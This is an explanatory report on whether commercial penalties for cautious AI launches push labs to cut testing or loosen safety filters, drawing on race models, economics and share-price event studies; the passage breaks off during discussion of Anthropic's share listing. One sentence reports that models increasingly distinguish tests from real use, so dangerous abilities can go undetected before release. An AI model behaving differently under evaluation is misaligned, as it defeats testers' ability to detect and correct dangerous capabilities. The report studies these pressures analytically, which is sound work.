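# How investors, users and the press respond to cautious AI releases, and what that does to safety margins

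## What a cautious launch is and how a penalty could work

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models are known as labs. A cautious launch is a release that a lab delays, limits to selected users or restricts with filters for safety reasons, at some commercial cost. Postponing a product that nobody was waiting for does not count, because the lab gives up nothing by doing so.

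The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes several such launches in 2025, in which companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Labs usually face this kind of uncertainty at a launch. A cautious lab loses sales or weeks of time right away, but if the caution works, nobody can point to the accident it prevented. This raises the worry that users, investors and the press punish careful labs, and that the labs learn to be less careful.

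A safety margin is whatever a lab does for safety beyond the least it could get away with, such as extra weeks of testing, a stricter filter or a higher bar for release. The legal minimum is low, so most of what a lab does for safety is margin, which the lab can withdraw. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks are a lab's own rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before training or release continues. Most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

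The launch penalty is the users, revenue, share value or reputation that a lab loses because a launch was cautious. The main difficulty is showing that caution caused the loss.

### Delay, limited access and strict filters

A lab that delays a model loses time against its rivals. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), which gives some idea of how short a delay labs consider significant. He also said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it is a fairly clear example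 of a safety margin. Anthropic had already put off one training run for more than a month to protect its model weights, the learned settings that make up a model, against theft. It disclosed this in the prospectus for its share sale (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*).

A lab loses customers when it limits access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release. The Next Web reported that the model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities in internal tests. OpenAI later chose a narrower restriction for its Astra model. It planned a broad release but reserved the strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

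Strict filtering keeps the model on sale but makes it worse to use. The lab runs a safeguard classifier, a program that flags possibly dangerous requests. The system then blocks each flagged request or sends it to a less capable model, an arrangement called a fallback. Some flagged requests are false positives, meaning they are harmless. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task. Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Fable 5, and customers complained about refusals.

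These measures need not all bring the same penalty. A delay takes nothing away from people who already use the current model, so investors are more likely than subscribers to notice it. Customers who can't use a restricted model may resent being excluded, or conclude that the model must be very good. A filter interrupts paying customers in the middle of a job, and may do so repeatedly.

Some delays that look like caution have other causes. A lab may delay a model because it performs badly. If investors then sell, they are reacting to bad news about the product, so the fall in share price is not evidence of how they view safety. Outsiders can rarely check the reason for a delay, and "we need more time for safety" is a more flattering explanation than poor performance. Withholding a model can also be good news about the product, since a lab that declares a model too dangerous to sell also advertises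 the model's power.

The other look-alike is a hold that a government orders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline (Roytburg 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Anthropic thought the flaws behind the order were minor and sent staff to Washington to argue against it. Any losses it suffered that week came from having released the models, so the episode would give other labs a reason to take more care. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that OpenAI might now think twice before shipping its next model. The June shutdown therefore shouldn't be counted as a launch penalty, which would discourage caution.

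### Three links, and what would test them

The worry about cautious launches is a chain of three claims, all of which must hold. The first is that users, investors or the press penalise caution (the penalty link). The second is that the lab responds by being less cautious, either at the next launch or partway through the current one (the response link). The third is that the precautions it gives up provided real protection rather than only friction (the safety link). If a lab loses customers but keeps its precautions, its owners are poorer but the public is no less safe. If it responds to complaints by removing only false alarms, everyone benefits.

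Evidence for the penalty link would be companies losing users, revenue or share value after cautious launches but not after similar launches without the caution. Complaints are not enough, because people keep paying for many products they complain about. Several cautious launches with no such loss, or with gains, would count against the link.

The effect of caution on revenue is hard to isolate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was a slowdown by the company's own standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and the data retention rules that came with Fable. He also mentioned claims that the season was slow. Only the data retention rules relate to caution, because Anthropic had at first required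 customer data to be stored so that it could monitor how businesses used the model. The quarterly total doesn't separate the effect of that requirement from the effect of a rival's better product.

The best evidence for the response link is a lab's own account of why it changed course. The next best is a change that comes soon after complaints and affects the features people complained about. For example, Axios reported that Anthropic dialled back some safeguards after customers objected to how often requests were refused. The link would look weak if labs kept their safeguards despite commercial losses, or if they had planned from the start to relax them once data came in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, a lab can absorb a penalty without relaxing its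 safeguards, but Amodei, as Anthropic's chief executive, has more reason than almost anyone to make this claim.

A lab can also respond to a penalty that has not yet happened. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company saw little sense in "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in The Next Web). *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites sources saying that in September 2026, after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown, Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra's momentum. The expectation of falling behind is enough to prompt either response, even if no customer has punished Anthropic. Such expectations also skew the record, because labs that expect a heavy penalty will avoid cautious launches. The cautious launches available for study therefore come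 disproportionately from labs that thought they could withstand the penalty, so finding no penalty among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Showing that a change affected safety requires measuring protection before and after it. A filter's protection can be measured by the share of dangerous requests it stops, and a delay's by what the extra weeks of testing turned up. Cutting two weeks in which testers usually find the worst faults narrows a lab's safety margin, while cutting two weeks that never turned up a fault probably just saves money. Testing time may also be more valuable than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected before release.

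### Who can impose the penalty

Subscribers and business customers can penalize a cautious launch most directly, because they can stop paying. A business can also move part of its work to a rival's model and keep its account open, so a penalty may appear as slower growth long before customers cancel.

Journalists and outside experts affect a lab's reputation, which in turn affects everyone else's decisions. They push in different directions, and some have criticised Anthropic for too little caution. Nolan reported that around the time of the company's stock market debut, several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe lab, and more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters.

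Investors' reactions are easiest to see when a company's shares trade publicly, because the price moves within minutes of the news. Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to Ortutay, and nearly all its cautious launches came earlier. Google's parent Alphabet and Meta have been public for years, and SpaceX, which has an AI division, listed in June 2026, but their share prices also reflect businesses such as advertising or rockets, so one model launch has only a small effect. OpenAI is still privately held. It filed confidentially for a listing in June without settling the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), and in late October Parekh (2026) wrote in a newsletter that the listing was expected the following year. If OpenAI's investors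 dislike a cautious launch, their reaction will show in the terms of a funding round months later, where it will be hard to separate from other influences.

Analysts have told investors to consider the cost of safety. One advised readers of Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. Anthropic gave a similar warning in its prospectus, EconoTimes reported. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares lower because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profit. These are all forecasts, and none measures an actual penalty.

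Shareholders who dislike Anthropic's caution can do little about it by voting. Under the structure set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to stockholders. Outside shareholders can still sell their shares. A lower share price makes raising capital more expensive and reduces the wealth of employees who own stock, so managers have reason to care about it even when outside shareholders cannot remove them.

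Staff matter because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Amodei says those companies "almost without fail" then took more interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If that is right, the same channels that could penalize caution also reward it, and the net effect is what matters. Amodei also concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". The recruiting story is one executive's recollection, but it fits the case of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns and spoke at the November protest.

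### A looser filter and a better one

Filters are the clearest example of why the safety link needs its own test. A safeguard classifier scores each request by how dangerous it appears, and the system steps in when the score is above a threshold the lab chooses. If the lab raises the threshold, fewer harmless requests trigger the filter, but so do fewer dangerous ones. To cut false positives without letting more dangerous requests through, the lab needs a classifier that better separates the two kinds of request.

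In an invented example, 100 of a million requests are dangerous. The lab's original filter stops 95 of those, along with 20,000 harmless ones. Customers complain, and the lab can either loosen the filter's threshold or build a better filter.

| | Dangerous requests stopped | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests stopped | Dangerous share of all stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 95 | 5 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
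| Looser threshold | 80 | 20 | 3,000 | 2.6% |
| Better classifier | 95 | 5 | 3,000 | 3.1% |

A filter can be quite accurate and still infuriate people. The original filter wrongly blocks only 2% of harmless requests, but dangerous requests are so rare that about 211 of every 212 requests it blocks are harmless.

Loosening the threshold and improving the classifier both cut false positives from 20,000 to 3,000, a fall of 85%, and users would notice no difference between them. The total number of stops is also nearly the same, at 3,080 with the looser threshold and 3,095 with the better classifier. The difference, 15 in a million, is the additional dangerous requests that the looser threshold lets through. This quadruples the number missed, from 5 to 20, and narrows the safety margin, while the better classifier keeps the number at 5.

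A narrower margin is sometimes the right choice. The looser threshold spares 17,000 harmless requests and lets through 15 more dangerous ones, or about 1,130 spared for each extra miss. The original filter was too strict if the typical dangerous request would lead to a minor nuisance, but loosening it would be a terrible choice if that request would lead to a working pathogen. Most people who weigh in on the choice have had harmless requests stopped by the filter, while much of the harm from a missed request would fall on people who have never used the model and have no occasion to complain.

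The lab also had a choice about how to use the better classifier. If it had still accepted 20,000 false positives, the classifier could probably have caught more than 95 of the dangerous requests. Instead, the lab kept the number caught at 95 and used the whole improvement to make the product more convenient, so its safety margin stayed the same.

Labs tend to announce the changes that customers will notice. When Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos, it promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity. The Axios account of the update gives no figure for the dangerous requests that the filters still catch. Anthropic concedes in general terms in its prospectus, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), that its safeguards "are incomplete" and may fail, but this doesn't show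 whether interventions fell because of a better classifier or a looser threshold. To tell, an outsider would need the results of running the old and new filters on the same set of dangerous test requests.

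## Models and laboratory games of speed against safety

A launch penalty makes the public less safe only if labs respond to it by taking less care. Economists and game theorists have modeled when a lab would do so. Their models differ mainly in whom the lab competes with and how much outsiders can see. Nobody has estimated these models from real launches, so they are more useful for working out when labs would respond than for predicting the size of the response.

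### How long a single lab would test

Suppose a lab has finished a model and must choose how many weeks to test it. If it releases the model at once, the chance of a serious accident is 10%. After t weeks of testing the chance is 0.10 × e^(−t/4), so it halves about every 2.8 weeks. An accident would do 1,000 units of harm, and the lab would bear a share s of that, its internalised share. Each week of testing costs the lab c in lost revenue and customers, including a launch penalty that grows with the delay.

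The lab's expected bill is its share of the expected harm plus the cost of the delay:

100 × s × e^(−t/4) + c × t

More testing pays for itself as long as it saves more than c per week. The weekly saving is 25 × s × e^(−t/4), which shrinks as testing goes on, and the lab should stop when the saving has fallen to c:

t = 4 × ln(25s/c)

If this number is negative, the lab does best not to test at all.

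| Share of harm the lab pays (s) | Weekly cost of delay (c) | Weeks of testing | Chance of accident | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6.4 | 2% | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.7 | 4% | 40 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2.8 | 5% | 50 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 100 |

Doubling the weekly cost cuts each lab's testing by 2.8 weeks and doubles its chance of an accident. The lab that pays for all the harm loses less than half of its testing. The lab that pays for 40% was testing for only 2.8 weeks, so it stops altogether, and expected harm rises by 50 units, compared with 20 for the first lab. A launch penalty therefore raises expected harm most when labs bear little of it, which is one reason to consider raising their share, s, through liability.

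If any delay annoys customers by the same amount, however long it lasts, the resulting one-off loss doesn't change the best length of a test, but it can lead a lab to skip testing entirely. At a weekly cost of 5, the lab that pays for everything gains about 48 units by testing instead of releasing immediately, so it would still test if the one-off loss were smaller than that. The lab that pays 40% gains only 6 units from testing, so a one-off loss of 7 would lead it to skip the test.

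All of this holds even if outsiders cannot see the testing, because the lab knows how its risk falls week by week and bears the loss if an accident happens. The formula fails if the lab misjudges how its risk falls. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) derives a curve of the same shape for tests of dangerous abilities, in which the chance that a set of tests misses a given level of danger falls exponentially as the tests' total sensitivity rises. But some weeks of testing may add more sensitivity than others. If the worst faults tend to turn up late, cutting the last two weeks reduces safety by more than the formula implies.

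### Rivals and the price of a week

The cost of a week depends on what rivals do in that week, though the formula treats it as fixed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a much-cited model of this dependence in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing one.

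A runner-up can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety, so the leader must keep its own safety low enough that the runner-up wouldn't gain from doing this. In the harshest version of the model, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The leader's safety level then equals its lead over the runner-up, which shrinks on average as more teams compete. If capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and every team knows all of them, the average lead is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

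Surprisingly, the race is safer when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A team that knows it is just behind the leader can be sure that a small cut in safety would put it in front, but a team that doesn't know where it stands would improve its odds of winning only slightly by making the same cut.

The model has no customers, investors or press, so nobody outside the race can reward or punish safety. Each team chooses once and cannot react when a rival speeds up. The race also has a finish line, and second place is worth much less than first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) questioned these last two assumptions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They wrote that AI development may be a race with no end, and that late entrants often do better than pioneers because they can copy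 the pioneers' research and know more about the market. If coming first is worth little, labs have less reason to trade safety for speed.

Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI, focused mainly on cases where coming first is worth a lot. They described responsible development as a collective action problem, in which every lab would be better off if all took care but each expects to gain by taking less. Whether a lab takes care depends on how much it trusts a rival to do the same, and on how it expects to fare if both take care, only it does, only the rival does, or neither does.

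A modest launch penalty can undo cooperation that needed no enforcement before, as an invented example shows. Two labs each value mutual care at 10, mutual racing at 5, racing against a careful rival at 9 and being careful alone at 2. A lab should then take care if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do so. If customers take 1 point from any lab that is careful, mutual care is worth 9, the same as racing against a careful rival, and being careful alone is worth 1. A lab that is certain its rival will take care is now indifferent, and a lab with any doubt should race.

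Askell and colleagues expect most buyers to know little about how safe an AI system is. In their simple model, each lab perfectly understands what the other does and says, though they concede that in reality it may be unclear whether a lab is keeping an agreement. They also treat companies as caring only about profit, which they do not believe but chose as a worst case. Labs would not race to the bottom if they paid for more of the harm they cause. Askell and colleagues use this to explain why there is no such race in established industries such as pharmaceuticals.

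### What a month is worth

In 2026 several economists tried to estimate how strong the pressure to race is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's chances of winning it.

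Gan took several inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With these inputs, the racing labs finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would finish in 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

The gap comes from what each lab demands in return for waiting. In Gan's model, slowing down by a month gives safety research more time and so lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. At full speed it is 1.39, which corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe. Labs under a common rule would accept another month if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which is also the monthly rate at which they discount future profit. A racing lab holds out for a cut of 0.083:

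N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Discounting accounts for 0.0025 of the 0.083. Another 0.005 comes from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the other two, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

This contest is the closest thing in the model to a launch penalty. A lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning. At the same rate, if all three labs had been level, a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026 would lower the delayed lab's chance of winning from 33% to about 31%.

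Gan got that figure by assuming that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then solving for the value of κ that would make them do so. Because the strength of the contest is inferred from racing, it cannot be evidence that the contest causes racing. Gan acknowledges that the assumption about computing power largely determines the contest's share of the 0.083. The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk also depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the extra risk disappears. If Gan first makes labs count all the danger they create, the contest explains only 39%. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the two figures are 69% and 20%.

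In the model, when one lab alone adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. However, the slower lab would gain by speeding up again.

More safety research also reduces the risk less than one might expect. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab devoted to safety research from 5% to 25%, the labs raced harder, putting 75% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%.

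Gan's model leaves customers out of the labs' payoffs, so nobody in it pays more for a safer product. The pressure to race would be weaker than Gan calculates if buyers left labs they thought reckless, or if arriving early did little for a lab's market position.

### Whether rivals slow down too

A lab loses less from a cautious launch if its rivals respond with caution too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if AGI is built. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition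 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

The same three economists find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to caution, because its competitors should then slow down as well. Gan's model is less reassuring. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps whether it wins or not, where N is the number of labs. This threshold is 3 times that value with three labs and 8 times with four. If the prize is below the threshold, the rivals speed up. Neither paper has data on which case applies to AI labs. Both results depend on rivals knowing that the cautious lab has slowed, so a promise they don't believe would have no effect.

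The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have written two papers on how quickly labs notice each other's choices. The first begins with the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

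In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each decide when to stop developing for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can end before disaster, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see it and may follow. If the news travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. The same happens, however fast the news travels, if each firm thinks it too likely that its rival would never stop. Faster news doesn't always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

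In their second paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the firms slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, where 1 is a firm's top development speed, and there is no danger while the leading firm stays level with safety research or behind it. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. The outcome depends on the risk of disaster that comes with racing:

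| Risk of disaster from racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or holding back can last |
| Above (1 − g)α | Holding back can last, racing by both cannot |

In the middle range, each firm does what it expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the risk is 0.9. A leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing. This small loss is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race.

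Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms can see a rival's progress only once it deploys a model, the rival can build a lead before they respond. In the middle range, with a limit on how dangerous racing can become, restraint survives only if the gap between building a model and deploying it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator who tracks internal progress could shorten that gap.

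This conflicts with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which teams cut more safety when they know more about each other. The results differ because those teams choose only once, so they can use what they know only to judge how much safety they must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves, so they can also use it to punish a rival that stops cooperating. AI labs release models every few months and watch each other closely, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better, though the one-choice model fits a lab that expects a single breakthrough to settle the race.

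In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, a disaster costs a firm only its own future profit, and customers and shareholders have no view on safety. If firms also cared about harm to others, they would find it easier to hold back.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary draft, models when labs choose to launch. Two labs improve their models over time, and whichever releases first takes the larger share of the market. Qi's equations imply that if the first lab gets 60% of the market, release happens when the product reaches two-thirds of its highest possible value, after allowing for the cost of waiting. If the first lab gets 75%, release happens at one-third. A promise to wait can hold only if others can see it and can tell when a lab breaks it.

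Qi assumes that better models are also safer, so customers who want quality are indirectly asking for safety. This may be true when the risk comes from careless mistakes, but it is false when a model gets better at designing pathogens. Extra development time then makes the model both more valuable and more dangerous, unless the lab spends that time on safeguards.

### Racing for money in the laboratory

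In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, put them in pairs and told each to act as a company racing the other to develop a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people.

In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end received 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Anyone who won or tied then risked losing all their earnings. That risk was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen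 Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

Two players who chose Safe for nine rounds would earn 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect 61 units in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version, so mutual racing was much worse than mutual safety in two of the three. The temptation to race was still strong in the 90% version, because a single Unsafe round against a rival who always played Safe would win the whole prize at a 10% risk of losing everything.

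The researchers' two preregistered predictions both failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often in the 60% and 90% versions, and a separate measure of their taste for risk did not predict their choices. This fits poorly with the testing formula, in which a lab that expects to lose more from an accident always takes more care. It is a reason to doubt that people weigh such losses as precisely as the formula requires, though it doesn't refute the formula, since there could still be an effect too small to detect.

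The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest was that players copied their rivals' risk-taking. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns after their planned tests had failed,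 so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

Players could see their rival's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. Labs see much less of each other, and a lab that wrongly suspects a rival of cutting corners might start cutting them too. The game also had no customers or investors, and an accident hurt only the player who caused it. It therefore supports one part of the worry about cautious launches, that people take more risks when a competitor does, but it doesn't test whether anyone outside the race punishes caution.

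### Buyers and shareholders who cannot see safety

Even without a race, a lab can lose by being careful if the people who pay it cannot tell how careful it is. George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. Sellers know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the average quality, so they offer an average price. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality and then the price. In one of Akerlof's examples, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and every car is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner. At any price p, only cars worth less than p to their owners are for sale. Their average quality is p/2, which is worth three-quarters of p to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though both sides could gain from trading any of them.

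Safety margins can disappear in the same way. If business customers can't tell a lab that tested for six weeks from one that tested for three, they will pay both the same, and the first lab will earn nothing for its extra three weeks. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot check for themselves.

Customers learn slowly from experience when accidents are rare. Suppose one lab has a 2% chance of an accident per launch and another has 4%, as in the first two rows of the testing table. After ten launches each, the first lab has an 82% chance of a clean record and the second 66%, so customers would often see no difference. Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can help markets where buyers can't judge quality, and credible outside testing could do the same for AI. His account also fails if buyers don't value safety, perhaps because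 the harm would fall on other people, and in that case better information would not help.

Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) applies a related idea to shareholders. Managers in the model care about both today's share price and the company's long-run value. Investors use current earnings to predict the company's future performance. Managers can secretly raise current earnings by giving up a larger amount of future earnings, for instance by skimping on maintenance.

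Investors in Stein's model expect managers to raise reported earnings by sacrificing long-run value, and they discount those earnings accordingly. On average, the higher earnings therefore do not raise the share price. But a manager who refuses to inflate earnings reports lower ones, and investors discount those too, so the company looks weaker than it is. Every manager therefore sacrifices long-run value to avoid looking worse than the rest.

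An AI lab could make this kind of hidden sacrifice by skipping two weeks of testing that would have pushed a launch into the next quarter. The pressure to do so is greatest when managers care most about the current share price, as they might before selling new shares. Stein's argument holds even if shareholders have nothing against safety, as long as they rely on earnings and don't see the testing.

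The model therefore fits quiet precautions better than announced ones. When Anthropic told the public it was delaying a training run for safety reasons, it gave investors an explanation for any lost revenue other than a weak business. If investors believed it, the trap Stein describes would not apply. A lab that wants to save time without alarming anyone has more reason to cut back on testing it never announced.

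### The race to the top

Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which competition for staff, customers and good press spreads a responsible practice from one lab to its rivals. His main evidence is that recruits told other companies why they had chosen Anthropic.

Such rewards reduce the weekly cost of testing in the formula. The lab that bears 40% of the harm and faces a weekly cost of 10 does no testing. If recruits and customers reward each week of testing with 5 units of benefit, the net cost falls to 5 and the lab tests for 2.8 weeks. Once rivals copy the practice, the first lab also falls less far behind when it waits. This argument keeps the logic of the race models and changes only the size of the net cost of testing, which Amodei's anecdotes cannot establish.

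The race to the top works only if outsiders can tell, at least in part, how safe a lab is. Researchers choosing an employer can probably judge this best, because they understand the work and can ask people who do it. Customers and journalists have to rely on what the lab publishes. The mechanism would fail if good researchers cared more about pay or working on the strongest model than about safety, or if rivals could get the same credit by adopting a safety practice in name only.

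It could work for precautions that outsiders can see, while Akerlof's and Stein's mechanisms weaken the rest. A lab might publish a stricter safety framework to attract researchers and, in the same month, cut two weeks of planned testing that nobody outside the company knew about.

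## Share prices after AI delays and releases

How long a lab tests a model depends on what a week of delay costs, and the theorists had to assume that cost. When a lab's shares trade publicly, we can in principle estimate it from the share price. Investors who think a delay will reduce future profits should sell when they hear of it, so the price should fall well before any customer leaves. In the most prominent case, however, the price rose. Anthropic's shares gained almost 16% on the day in November 2026 when it announced a delay for safety. But a lot else happened to the shares that day, so estimating how much of the rise the delay could explain requires a way to separate the effects.

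### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to the company's own news. An event study estimates what a share would have returned on a given day without the news, and attributes the difference between that estimate and the actual return to the news.

The analyst first fixes the moment when investors learned of the event, which may be earlier than the official announcement if word leaked. Next comes the estimation window, a stretch of ordinary trading that ends before the event and often lasts between 120 and 250 trading days. The analyst compares the share's daily returns over that window with those of a market index and fits a line:

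expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average daily return when the market is flat. The analyst puts the market's return on the day of the news into the formula to get the share's expected return for that day. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

A hypothetical company has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. On the day it announces a delay, the index falls 1% and the company's shares fall 6%. The market accounts for a fall of 1.5%, which leaves an abnormal return of −4.5%.

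How unusual this gap is depends on how far the share usually strays from the line. If the daily gaps in the estimation window had a standard deviation of 2%, chance alone would produce one this large on about one day in 40, and most researchers would call the result statistically significant. With a standard deviation of 4%, chance would produce one on about one day in four.

Researchers therefore prefer to average over many announcements, so that unrelated news mostly cancels out. A. Craig MacKinlay's *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997), a standard guide to the method, uses 600 quarterly earnings reports from 30 large American companies as its example. The average abnormal return was about +1% on the day of good news and −0.7% on the day of bad news, effects too small to detect in a single report.

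Contamination is harder to deal with. If a company announces a delay and strong sales on the same morning, the abnormal return combines the effects of both, and no formula can separate them. Rivals can also contaminate the index. If investors expect a competitor to win the customers that a delayed lab loses, the competitor's shares rise, and the index rises too if the competitor is a large part of it. The expected return is then too high, so the delay looks more costly than it was. An index of only AI companies makes this problem worse, although it is better at filtering out news that affects the whole industry.

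The method also measures only how investors react to surprises. If they already expect occasional delays from a lab, its share price will already be lower and may not move when the lab announces one.

### The rise on 30 November 2026

Anthropic set its offer price at $83 on 18 November, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. They opened at $111.50 and closed 17% above the offer price (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026). On the second day they were down more than 10% (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, 2026). The company was then worth about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook said that investors had already priced in most of the company's growth plan (Reuters, *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026).

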